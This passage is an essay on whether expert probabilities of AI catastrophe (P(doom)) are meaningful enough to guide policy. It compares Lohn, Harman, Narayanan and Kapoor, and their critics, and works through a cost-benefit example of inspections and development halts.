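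A single figure also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. If you assume that the unseen sides resemble these, you will say that the probability of a star is 1/3, even though you know nothing about half the die. Lohn shows that two experts who both say 25% could also differ in how much evidence they have. One might divide all her confidence between catastrophe (0.25) and no catastrophe (0.75). The other might see very little evidence for a catastrophe (0.001), slightly more against it (0.003), and be ignorant about the remaining 0.996. She would also say 25% if she considered only the evidence she has, because 0.001 is a quarter of the 0.004 total.

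Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. This should make it easier to tell the two experts apart, but Harman's objection still applies. A person who didn't have 0.25 in mind is even less likely to have had 0.996 in mind, and her three answers could depend on wording as much as her single answer did. A verbal answer, such as "I have almost nothing to go on", might be more reliable.

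People can report a different probability without having changed their minds. The graduates who went from 2% to 1 in 30 million had presumably not learned in between that AI was safe. Carlsmith's estimate could move from 3% to 8% with his mood, though his later revision to over 10% is outside the range he had attributed to moods. A person may also become more worried but keep saying 10% to be consistent with her earlier answer.

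*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people answered identical surveys before and after a Harvard event, with a median answer of 70% afterwards. Because the survey didn't change, its wording and answer boxes can't explain a rise. The talk may have persuaded people, or it may have left them with vivid stories that would fade within a week. Another survey a few months later would help to distinguish these explanations, especially if it also asked people to compare AI with other dangers.

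### Should governments ignore the figures?

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They describe three ways a forecaster could justify a figure to a sceptic. She could use the frequency of similar past events, as insurers do for car accidents, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction from AI. She could deduce it from a reliable theory, as scientists partly do for asteroids by relating the energy of an impact to how often impacts of that size occur. No such theory exists for technology and government. The third way is to rely on her own judgement, and they call the resulting numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers".

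That phrase sounds like Harman, but Narayanan and Kapoor are objecting to the evidence, whereas Harman objected that people lack explicit numerical degrees of belief. An actuary who calculates that a driver has a 4% chance of an accident this year may have had no degree of belief about it until she looked at her tables, yet an insurer can safely rely on her figure. A being with unlimited memory that stored a probability for every combination of propositions would predict AI catastrophe no better than anyone else with the same poor evidence. So a government can't dismiss the figures just because nobody had them in mind beforehand. It must also argue that the evidence is too weak to support them.

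The two complaints overlap on whether people have a single number to report. Forecasting contests use scoring rules that give a person the best expected score for reporting her true belief. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this assumes her belief is a single value, when it tends to be a wide range. If she has only a range, she has no single true value to report, even when honesty is rewarded.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help us much in judging their estimate of AI risk either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never says less than 1%, and so exaggerates every smaller risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. So no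 one could make enough forecasts in a lifetime to show whether their 1% estimate should have been one in a million.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for long-run and unique events are useful and can inform policy. She also argues that forecasts let people track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement scenarios and verbal predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for this reason. The remaining dispute is whether people who predict test scores well also predict extinction well, and there is no way to check that.

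The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology in their essay. If a probability just expresses a person's uncertainty, she doesn't need past cases to have one. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events. They object to a government restricting people's freedom because of a number that nobody can justify to the people who lose out. A Bayesian can explain what the number means without giving the owner of a small software company any reason to accept it.

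Englander makes a stronger reply in a comment on the essay, arguing that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or would make matters worse. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander agrees, but adds that the policies should also make sense if the risk is high.

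Replacing numbers with words would not make the advice clearer. Narayanan and Kapoor want to "cut the charade of quantification", partly because officials interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%. But words are just as ambiguous. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* cites research in which people assigned numbers to phrases, and the middle half of the answers for "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points.

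How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. Suppose a government values the loss from a catastrophe at $100 trillion, and a $1 billion inspection scheme would reduce the probability of one by a tenth. The scheme is worth the money if that probability is above 1 in 10,000. The median AI expert's 3% and the median superforecaster's 0.38% are both well above that, so the government needn't decide between them. Now suppose a halt to some AI development would cost $1 trillion and halve the probability. The halt is worthwhile only if the probability is above 2%, so the two groups' figures lead to opposite decisions. At the graduates' 1 in 30 million, neither measure is worthwhile, so the case for even the inspection scheme depends on whether their first or second answer is more accurate.

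The government would also have to know that inspections reduce the risk by a tenth, which is no easier to estimate. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that we can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody intervenes, but companies building AI always do some work to keep it controllable, so it is hard to say what "no intervention" would mean for AI.

Specialists in risk still see a use for expert judgement when data are scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop, calls formal methods of collecting it invaluable in such cases, though slow and expensive, and notes that few people understand both AI development and the particular danger in question. Some participants were encouraged by recent work in which language models, acting as experts, gave estimates close to those of real experts. Using models this way would save money,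 but their agreement with human experts is reassuring only where the experts have a basis for their answers. They may have one for narrower questions, such as how often a certain kind of cyberattack succeeds. An official who hears that the chance of extinction is 10% would do better to ask the expert what would have to happen first, and which of those steps she has evidence about.
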